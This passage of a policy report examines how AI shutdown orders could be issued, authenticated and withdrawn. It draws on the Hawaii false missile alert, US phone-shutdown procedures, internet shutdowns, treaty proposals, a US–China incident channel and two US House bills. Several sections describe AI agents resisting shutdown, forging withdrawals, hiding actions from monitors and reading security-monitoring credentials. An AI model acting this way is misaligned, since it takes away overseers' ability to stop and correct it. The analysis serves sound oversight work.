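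The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, investigated the false alert. Its preliminary report left open whether the officer really had misunderstood the drill, as Next TV's *FCC* notes, but the final report accepted that he had. The supervisors had also misunderstood each other, so nobody was properly overseeing the drill. But Hawaii's emergency management agency had let one person send a missile alert without confirmation from a second officer, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Hawaii's own investigators also blamed poor software design and weak management controls, NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* reports.

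The officer's message was technically authentic because it came from the right agency, through the right system, and from an employee authorized to send it. A second officer might have caught the mistake, but only if she had heard the drill announcement correctly. Two signers provide little more protection than one if both rely on the same misleading information.

The agency knew within minutes that no missile was coming. At about 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but did not tell people who had already received it that it was false. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the first authoritative correction appeared on social media at 8:20, and the correction through the alert system came at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The state had no plan for correcting a false alarm, so staff had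 to work out what kind of message they could send and then write it. The governor learned at 8:09 that the alert was false but could not post this on Twitter until 8:24, partly because he did not know his password.

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators that the delay in correcting the alert had made the panic worse. The FCC had already warned in an early February statement that the false alarm damaged the credibility of alerts, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. Hawaii's agency responded by requiring two people to approve both tests and real alerts, and by preparing a correction that staff could send within seconds.

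An AI shutdown channel needs similar preparations. An authority should write and test the withdrawal message before it issues any order, and should give the duty officer the credentials to send it. Everyone who received the order must also receive the withdrawal, because cancelling the order at the ministry would not help a data centre that had already acted on it.

### Who may switch off a mobile network?

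The United States has had a procedure for emergency shutdowns of mobile phone service since 2006. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials in New York cut mobile service in four road tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. They gave the carriers and the public no warning. A presidential advisory committee of telecommunications executives, NSTAC, found that this had caused confusion when people most needed their phones. This led to the procedure, called Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303).

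In the outline NSTAC has published, a state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's deputy or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may ask for a shutdown. It can cover a small area, such as a tunnel or bridge, or a whole metropolitan area. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center for Communications, a federal office that authenticates it. The centre's staff question the requester to find out whether the shutdown is necessary, and then notify the carriers in the affected area. When the need has passed, the centre uses a similar process to restore service.

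Much of this would suit an AI emergency. Carriers need to trust only one centre, which they already work with, instead of having to recognise the voices of 50 state officials. The centre checks the caller's identity and also whether a shutdown is needed, which no digital signature can establish. But the process is voluntary for the carriers, and NSTAC's outline includes no time limit or role for a court. A single centre is also an obvious target for an impostor or an attack.

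The questions are secret. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request with DHS for the full text of SOP 303. EPIC wanted to know when the government believed it could cut off phone service, and pointed to an incident in San Francisco the previous year.

On 11 August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, turned off mobile service in its downtown underground stations for about three hours. Protesters were planning to use their phones to coordinate a demonstration over a fatal shooting by BART police. BART did not use SOP 303 or need any carrier's consent, because it owned the underground equipment and could cut the power to it. Passengers uninvolved in the protest also lost service and could not call emergency services from their phones.

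BART later limited such shutdowns to extraordinary circumstances, and in 2013 California passed a law that generally requires a court order first. SOP 303 would not have prevented the incident, because it is a procedure for requesting a shutdown and BART could shut off its own equipment without making a request. An AI developer or data-centre operator could do the same with its own systems.

DHS released almost none of the text that EPIC had requested, arguing that someone who knew the verification method could impersonate an official and shut down a network, or interfere with its restoration. A federal district court ordered disclosure in November 2013. The appeals court reversed the order in February 2015, accepting that publication could endanger people near an unexploded bomb. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The courts did not decide whether the shutdowns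 themselves were lawful.

DHS's argument is reasonable for a system that depends on secret questions, but it is also a reason to authenticate AI shutdown orders with digital signatures instead. Only the private keys would then have to stay secret, so a government could publish the rules on who may order a shutdown, for what reason and for how long, and outsiders could check whether officials had followed them. Some operational details, such as duty officers' phone numbers, would still need protection.

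### When a genuine order is the abuse

The best-documented abuse of shutdown powers involves the internet. In their annual count, the digital rights organisation Access Now and a coalition of other groups recorded 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. Myanmar had 85 and India 84, together 57% of the total.

The coalition counts deliberate disruptions that make the internet or another electronic communication service unusable for a particular population or place. That includes slowing a connection until it is useless and blocking individual platforms. Researchers combine news reports, government orders and accounts from local groups with technical measurements of traffic. They probably miss shutdowns in places with few journalists or little monitoring. An evening without mobile data in one district and a national blackout can each count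 as one shutdown, so the total is a poor measure of how many people lost service or for how long.

Governments that shut down the internet usually cite public safety, national security or false rumours, and some do it to stop cheating in school exams. Access Now compares these explanations with events at the time. By its own interpretation of those events, it linked 103 of the 2024 shutdowns to armed conflict and 74 to protests or political instability. Armed groups or neighbouring states, rather than the country's own government, imposed some of the conflict shutdowns.

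Internet shutdowns vary widely in length. Iraq has often cut access for a few hours on exam mornings. On 29 September 2025, the Taliban ordered a shutdown that left Afghanistan with almost no internet or phone service for about two days. In Jammu and Kashmir, the Indian authorities cut communications in August 2019 and did not restore full-speed mobile internet until February 2021, 18 months later.

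India's detailed rules for internet shutdowns specify which senior officials may order one, require written reasons and send each order to a review committee. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. A limit of 15 days per order followed in November, but officials in Jammu and Kashmir issued new orders until the following February. An expiry date protects against an order that officials forget to end, but it does much less against officials who want the shutdown to continue, unless someone independent has to approve each renewal.

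Authentication does not help against abusive orders either. The carriers know the orders are genuine and obey because the government licenses them. A secure channel for AI shutdowns might even make abuse easier, because an official could stop a service with less effort and less chance that someone along the way would refuse.

### Comparing the failures

| Case | Cause | Authentication | Reach | Time to restore |
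|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish stop signals, August 2023 | Forgery | None | Nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed | About 2.5 hours near Szczecin; later, minutes per train |
| Polish signalling fault, March 2022 | Faulty software update | The update came from the real supplier | 13 of 23 railway divisions | Up to two days |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Intruder sent genuine commands | Modems trusted the management network | Tens of thousands of modems | Days for the network, weeks for many customers |
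| Triton, 2017 | Malicious software in safety controllers | Key switches left in the wrong position | One plant, stopped twice | Not disclosed |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Misunderstood drill | Real officer, but no second approval | Whole state | 38 minutes to correct the alert |
| BART, August 2011 | Owner's decision to disrupt a protest | None needed | Downtown underground stations | About 3 hours |
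| Jammu and Kashmir, 2019–21 | Government order | Carriers knew the order was genuine | Whole region | 18 months for full-speed mobile internet |

Of the failures in the table, only the forged Polish signals would clearly have failed a check on the sender's identity. Forgery deserves attention because it is cheap and almost anyone might try it, but an authority that spent its whole budget on signatures would not prevent most of these failures.

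The longest interruption came from a lawful authority that did not want to restore service. In most of the other cases, once everyone understood what had happened, they agreed that the stop should end, and the delay depended on how well they had prepared. Viasat's customers waited for weeks because the commands had damaged data on their modems. AI shutdown orders should therefore stop a service without deleting the weights, settings or keys needed to restart it, except in the rare case where the purpose is to destroy a dangerous model.

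The Polish experience also suggests that authentication is easier to build in early than to add later. Replacing radios on thousands of trains has taken years, and replacing AI chips already in use would be similarly slow. Orders to developers and data centres are easier to secure because they have far fewer recipients, few of which have a shutdown protocol to replace. That advantage will shrink once governments and companies start relying on whatever improvised system they adopt first.

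Unlike a train or a modem, an AI might try to avoid being switched off. The people behind the Triton attack had to find the safety system, study it and write software for it. A capable agent already inside a company's network could do some of that work much faster. In July OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, though there is no public evidence that they used them to prevent a shutdown. An agent might block a stop order or forge a withdrawal. It might also send so many false orders that staff began to ignore them, or use a genuine shutdown channel against the AI systems defenders were using to find it.

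A plant's designers also know its safe state, and a stopped train is usually safe. But stopping an AI service may be safe for one customer and harmful for another, such as a hospital that depends on it.

These cases cannot show how often shutdown channels fail, because they became well known through something going wrong. Nearly all of them are also false shutdowns, which are hard to overlook. An accident report may mention that a stop signal was never sent or arrived too late without anyone counting this as a failure of the channel.

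Poland has some of the records needed for a proper estimate. Z Biegiem Szyn reports that the country's railway accident commission separates stop signals sent by railway staff, both justified and unjustified, from those sent by unknown people. Developers and data-centre operators could keep a similar log of every stop order, including drills, refusals and orders that arrived too late. Nobody could calculate a failure rate for AI shutdowns either without counting the genuine orders that worked.

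## Exercises and plans for stopping AI in several countries

No government has tried to stop an AI system running in several countries at once. The Commerce Department's June order bound one American company, and OpenAI could halt its agents without anyone's permission. The evidence about an international stop therefore comes from planning studies, exercises and a diplomatic channel between the United States and China that is a few months old.

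### What studies and exercises can predict

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) described some of the problems that arose in 2026. It found that there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that AI companies had no consistent approach to escalating warnings. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Eleven months later, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the suspicious ExploitGym run.

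They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and governments should consider mandatory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. The long delay in reporting the Medicare incident supports the case for mandatory reporting. But a reporting law would not have helped in the first days of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

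*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US federal government would handle three emergencies: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a model's weights, or users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Shutting down the service might be enough in the biological case but would do nothing about stolen weights, so an agency that had rehearsed only one of these emergencies could be badly prepared for another. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

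In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of officials and executives and decide what to do as the organisers reveal a scenario step by step. To test a shutdown across two countries, the organisers might recruit duty officers from both governments, a developer, a cloud provider and some data-centre managers. They could announce that dangerous agents are running in both countries and later send a forged order to resume service. The most useful results would be how long each player took to receive, authenticate and act on the shutdown order, and whether anyone obeyed the forged one.

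Exercises are better at finding obstacles than at proving readiness. If players lose an hour because nobody has the night manager's phone number, they would probably lose that hour in a real emergency too. But a quick decision to shut down proves little, because the players have cleared their diaries, expect a crisis and will not lose any customers. Even if an exercise reproduced reality perfectly, ten successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

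Even a good exercise can achieve little by itself. In 2019 the American government ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation of an influenza pandemic, with a dozen states. Participants ran short of medical equipment and could not agree on which agency was in charge. Both problems recurred a year later in the Covid-19 pandemic. Organisers can also overrule an awkward result. In Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in 2002, the general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers returned the ships to play and restricted what he could do next.

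### What a coordinated halt would need

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, say that governments might need the capacity to restrict training, inference and post-training (further training that improves or redirects a finished model). They list more than thirty technical and administrative measures that could provide these capacities and grade how ready each one is. A grade of "high" means that no technological hurdle remains, though the politics may still be very hard.

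The table gives their grades for some of these measures. The last column is an assessment of whether each measure depends on knowing where the chips are.

| Measure | Readiness | Does it depend on chip location? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments from chipmakers and distributors | High | It supplies the locations |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Yes, inspectors need an address |
| Restricting computing at a data centre | High | Yes |
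| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium | Yes, at first; it makes later tracking easier |
| Shutting down chip factories | High | No, only on the factories' locations |
| Limiting the release of model weights | High | No |
| Banning some research on better algorithms | Medium | No |
| Controls built into chips | Low | Not if the chip needs an expiring licence |

Most measures that could stop a running AI system within hours require knowing where its chips are. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of chips to begin soon because it will become harder as more chips spread. Chip factories are easier to find, but closing them would not stop the chips already in use.

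An appendix to the paper deals with emergencies. The first task is to find the hardware running the rogue AI, for instance by tracing its internet address. Barnett and colleagues think tools that recognise AI-written text might help, but that the search could be effectively impossible if many copies were running on hijacked personal computers. Meanwhile, cloud providers, banks and online job platforms could try to slow the AI's spread by checking that their customers are real people, and governments could campaign to persuade the public not to help it.

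The appendix also calls for circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to keep failures caused by AI from spreading. These could reduce the damage even if nobody found the AI. The last resort is to disable electronics over a wide area, using measures like those Vermeer studied for RAND. Barnett and colleagues call this an initial list and do not explain who would give the orders or how foreign recipients would authenticate them.

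### Who could trigger a halt under a treaty?

In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would require close oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit these models and their developers' security and management. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

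This plan gives the decision to the institutes, whose staff understand the evidence. It would work best for a model still in training, when auditors have time to run tests. In an overnight crisis, the institutes would have to reach a decision together, and each country would still need someone with the legal power to enforce it. The treaty might let any one institute order a 24-hour pause but require several to extend it. A member could abuse even a pause that short, perhaps by stopping a competitor the day before a launch, so the treaty would also need to limit how often each member could order one.

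Other plans are less suited to an emergency. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Andrea Miotti and others, proposes a treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for two decades. It relies on licences for large training runs and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Barnett and colleagues outline a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the acute emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of computing. That sequence seems realistic, but governments would need a working shutdown channel at the start, when they had only just become worried enough to build one.

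*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, would rely on deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage any rival's project that seemed likely to produce a destabilising AI. Any state could trigger a stop without anyone's agreement, but it would be relying on its own intelligence gathering, and a mistake would amount to an attack on another country's infrastructure. The victim might not be able to tell whether the attacker had acted out of fear or ambition.

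Compliance with any treaty is easiest to verify at large sites that states have declared. Satellites can see whether cooling equipment is running, and inspectors can check the chips, the power use and the generators on site. Suppose a country says it has switched off 100 data centres but secretly keeps five of them running. If inspectors visit ten at random, they have a 42% chance of finding at least one that is still running. Twenty visits raise the chance to 68%.

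Inspectors cannot find undeclared sites by making random visits to declared ones. If a country has a million accelerators and hides a tenth of them, the hidden chips could fill 12,500 servers of eight chips each, far more than are needed to run a group of agents as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face. Shipment records would narrow the search, but they would not include smuggled chips or chips the country made itself.

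### Two states that must stop together

Suppose state A finds a dangerous fault in its most advanced AI and believes that state B's system shares it. A sends B a notice asking that both shut their systems down at noon. B wonders whether A has invented the fault to gain time, or will switch off only the computers that B can see. A has similar doubts about B.

The table shows one possible set of values for the outcomes, measured against both states carrying on. The units are arbitrary.

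| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | Both gain 10 | A loses 5, B gains 6 |
| A carries on | A gains 6, B loses 5 | No change for either |

With these values, each state would rather stop if the other does, because escaping a shared danger is worth more than getting ahead. But neither wants to stop alone. If *p* is B's estimate of the probability that A will really stop, B should stop when

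10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 6*p*

This simplifies to *p* > 5/9, or about 56%. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that the notice is honest and, if it is, a 70% chance that A will stop everything. Either doubt alone would leave *p* at 70%, and B would stop. Together they reduce *p* to 49%, so B carries on and both states stay in danger. If inspections raised B's confidence in A's compliance to 85%, *p* would be just under 60% and B would stop.

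A digital signature would reassure B that the notice came from A's government, but not that A's government was telling the truth. A could support its claim by sharing a demonstration of the fault for B's engineers to run on their own system. The demonstration might also teach B how to exploit A's system, so A would probably want to stop that system before sending it.

If carrying on alone were worth 12 instead of 6, inspections would not help, because B would do better by carrying on whether or not A stopped. The two states would need penalties for cheating, or a reason to value the lead less. The chances of a joint stop therefore depend heavily on whether leaders believe the danger threatens their own country too.

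Unreliable communication makes coordination harder still, as the two generals' problem in computer science shows. Two armies can win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger between them. If one general proposes a time, he needs to know that the other received the message, and the other needs to know that his reply arrived. Every confirmation needs another confirmation, so the generals can never both be completely certain. In practice, two governments can reduce the doubt to a tolerable level by using several independent links and agreeing beforehand how many confirmations are enough.

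The two states could also stop in stages, each switching off a tenth of its chips and letting the other check before continuing. Neither would then lose much if the other cheated. But if every check took six hours, ten stages would take 60 hours, slightly longer than the whole July attack on Hugging Face. Staged stopping would therefore work much better for two long training runs than for agents that are already attacking people.

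A could instead stop at once for 24 hours and extend the stop only if B followed. B would not have to trust A's promise if it could check A's data centres that day. A would risk falling only a day behind.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have, at least formally, a channel for reporting AI incidents, which took them three years to establish. In 2023 officials from both countries discussed an emergency line for AI, and a large American delegation went to talks in Switzerland the following year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of an emergency line in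 May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments announced the alert system later that week, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

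The U.S. and Chinese statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical and very short. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI", because President Trump dislikes the usual term. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed his new name for it.

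Neither statement defines an incident, commits the recipient of a message to do anything or explains how the recipient would check that the message is genuine. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments may have settled some of this privately.

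Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that one trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous agent breaking into systems in the US or China. He says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

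The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, carried written messages, and its operators sent test messages every hour. With a similar routine, the Americans and Chinese would know within an hour if their link had failed, but neither side could be sure the other would answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

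Progress since September has been mostly diplomatic. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to some advanced chips, and Beijing objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, Global Times, 2026).

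Bessent said afterwards that the leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue. Neither side appears to have published any result from that round.

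### Would a rival exploit the halt?

Many American officials would refuse to stop because they expect China to carry on. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so it has a reason to use any pause to do so. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials, in turn, naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The November chip restrictions must have strengthened that view.

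A state could gain only a little by cheating during a short emergency stop. If a training run takes 90 days, a three-day halt delays it by about 3%. A two-week halt would delay it by about 16%, which a close competitor might well notice. But during the two-decade stop proposed in *A Narrow Path*, a state that cheated for even a few years could gain a decisive lead.

Good monitoring can limit the advantage of cheating without being perfect. If each side may restart as soon as it detects cheating, a cheater gains only the time before it is caught. Inspectors who notice a secret training run within three days are a much better safeguard than inspectors who take six months. This works only for cheating that they eventually find, so a well-hidden data centre remains a serious problem.

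Some emergency stops do not depend on what rivals do. A country gains nothing by letting an agent run on the country's computers after it has escaped its owner's control. OpenAI made its pauses in 2026 without asking competitors to do the same.

The objection is most persuasive when a dangerous system still obeys its owner. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks threatens everyone if criminals get it, but a government may want to keep it for its own intelligence service. It might agree to end public access and keep using the model in secret. Other states could confirm that public access had ended, but it would be much harder to confirm that the government had stopped using its own copy.

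## Shutdown powers in United States bills and state action

An agreement between governments to halt a dangerous model would achieve little if no federal official could lawfully order American developers to stop. No federal law clearly gives an official that power, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls instead. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, House members introduced two bills that would create that power.

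Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which would regulate frontier developers more generally. Its section 8 covers emergency orders.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
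|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Companies covered | Those that sell access to frontier AI and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Any developer that has trained a frontier model or begun to |
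| Models covered | Computing for development would cost over $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Training | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Internal use | Unclear | Yes |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing on request within 10 days; a court only after a final order |
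| Withdrawal | No rule | Required once the stated criteria are met or the risk has passed |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Technical readiness | Companies must be able to shut down | No explicit duty |
| Checking compliance | The Secretary must verify it | No duty to verify |

### What has to happen before an order

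Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can act only after a covered incident. One kind is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds, which need not involve any harm, include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this covers an agent that skips a task and hides that it did so. The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a trivial one should not lead to a full shutdown, but the bill leaves that judgement to the Secretary.

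The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurs, but only against a much larger danger. The bill requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", without specifying a probability or number of days.

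If testers found a danger before anyone was hurt, as in the jailbreak of Fable 5, the Homeland Security Secretary would have no covered incident to act on. The Commerce Secretary might be able to act, but the help the model gives must not be publicly available, so he would have to address Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do the same things. A separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can find the information somewhere other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Lawyers could therefore argue for some time about whether a rival's chatbot makes dangerous help "publicly available".

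The bills also measure model size differently. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same money will buy more. The new under secretary could raise the FRONTIER threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year and could broaden or narrow them.

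### Preparing for a shutdown and checking it

The Kill Switch Act's provisions on preparation are much stronger. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the system entirely. After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the weights and the records of what the system did, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

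The copy that OpenAI overlooked in July shows why a company's confirmation is not enough. The bill also excuses a minor violation or technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that overlooked a running copy might rely on this clause, and 30 days is far too long if the copy is dangerous. Oddly, the government's voluntary standards for shutting models down are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the compulsory rule.

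Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require developers to rehearse a shutdown. Large developers would have to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they respond to safety incidents, which might lead some of them to rehearse one. The Commerce Secretary could still order a suspension and find that the company had never tested whether it could carry one out. If the Attorney General learned that the company had disobeyed the order, he could ask a court for an injunction.

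The section deals better with copies and variants. Unless it provides otherwise, an order covers any version made by changing the model's weights, and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. An order also binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer in the activity it restricts, which could include a cloud provider that keeps serving the model. It would not bind someone who downloaded open weights and runs them independently of the developer.

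### How an order would end

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act needs only a preliminary determination of risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary may then issue a final order, which requires a written factual finding and lasts 90 days, and may renew it for up to 90 days at a time with a new finding. A model could be off for 135 days before the first renewal. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so the Secretary could keep extending a shutdown, as Indian officials did in Jammu and Kashmir, but would have to justify each renewal on the facts at the time.

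A developer that asks for a hearing on the day it receives a provisional order should get a decision by day 30. The order then lapses by day 37 unless a final order replaces it. The Secretary must show the developer the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. He also chooses the hearing officer. The developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issues a final one.

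A Secretary could therefore suspend a model for up to 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it in court. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so it would have fitted within that period. The bill does prevent the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on essentially the same facts, and it requires him to send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

The Kill Switch Act gives developers earlier access to a court, since they can petition the federal appeals court in Washington as soon as they receive an order. It protects them less in other respects, because an order has no expiry date and the Secretary does not have to state what would end it. A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if five days pass without an answer. A company that repairs the fault on the sixth day has missed the deadline and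 has no right under the bill to ask again. The Secretary could still lift the order, but the company would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

By contrast, a FRONTIER order must state the criteria for its withdrawal and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The developer can apply for withdrawal at any time, and the Secretary must decide within 14 days. If the criteria are met, the Secretary must withdraw the order.

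### When an unreleased model causes harm in a test

Suppose a developer that earns $2 billion a year from its released models is testing an unreleased one for hacking skills. Training the new model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and cost well over $100 million in computing. During the test, the model's agents get onto the internet and damage several companies' systems, causing $150 million in losses but no injuries.

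The loss is large enough for the Kill Switch Act, and the company earns enough from its other models to count as a covered entity on the most natural reading. But a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Secretary could argue that the agents left the test when they left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and this one was no longer under control. The company could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The company might be right, in which case the government could not order a shutdown and the company would not have to report the incident within the usual 15 days.

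That is a serious flaw in a bill whose sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack, which also began in a structured test. Some exclusion is reasonable, because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown and would probably do so less if every successful experiment counted as an emergency. But the drafters could exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not exclude testing, and section 8 covers development and internal use, so it can apply to a model that has not been released. The difficulty is the size of the harm, since a loss of $150 million is well below $1 billion and some of it may not count as damage to property. The Secretary would have to find that the incident revealed a present or impending risk of much greater harm. He probably could if agents were still active in hospital networks, but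 probably not if the developer had already stopped them and fixed the flaw, in which case there would also be less need for an order.

The bill would also make the Secretary more likely to learn of a dangerous incident or risk. It requires developers to report a loss of control, and large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office also describes independent organisations that would assess the largest developers. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

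The Kill Switch Act would not apply to a start-up with no product on sale, however dangerous its model, because the start-up would have no outside customers and no revenue. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum revenue for an emergency order. But the developer of a model still in its first training run could argue that the model had not yet used 10²⁶ operations and so was not yet a frontier model. The Kill Switch Act does not list training among the activities the Secretary may stop. He could argue that the list is not exhaustive because it gives actions an order "may include", but a court might not accept that those two words allow him to halt a training run.

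### Is the order genuine, and where does it apply?

Neither the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets out how a recipient authenticates an order. A FRONTIER order takes effect "upon service on the frontier developer", but the section does not specify a signature, a number to call or an approved delivery method. Elsewhere, the bill requires a secure method for assessors to submit reports to the government, but it has no such requirement for orders the government sends to developers.

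A FRONTIER order would include several of the fields in a well-designed shutdown message. It must identify the developer and the model, describe the restrictions and their basis, set a timetable for compliance and state the conditions for withdrawal. It does not have to include a sequence number to prevent replay. The Kill Switch Act does not prescribe the contents of an order. Its voluntary standards could include a format and a method of authentication, but they do not have to.

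Neither the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 requires a second official to approve an order or protects the shutdown channel from intruders. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consult two other senior officials but does not need their agreement. The Commerce Secretary can overrule his own adviser. These checks offer weak protection against a mistaken or abusive order and none against an impostor. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer would have to confirm its compliance to a department that had never sent the order, so a forgery might come to light quickly, but only after the model had been shut down.

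The penalties would encourage developers to obey an order before verifying it. Ignoring a real order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day under one bill and prison for executives under the other, while obeying a forged one carries no penalty. Customers may still sue a company that obeys a forged order, and neither the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 protects it from those lawsuits. A forger could exploit this imbalance. Congress could easily reduce the problem by requiring signed orders and shielding companies that comply in good faith after checking the signature.

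Publication might help third parties check whether an order is genuine. The Commerce Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and withdrawals, with redactions, but not provisional orders. A cloud provider that received a forwarded copy of an order during the first weeks of an emergency might therefore have no public record to compare it with.

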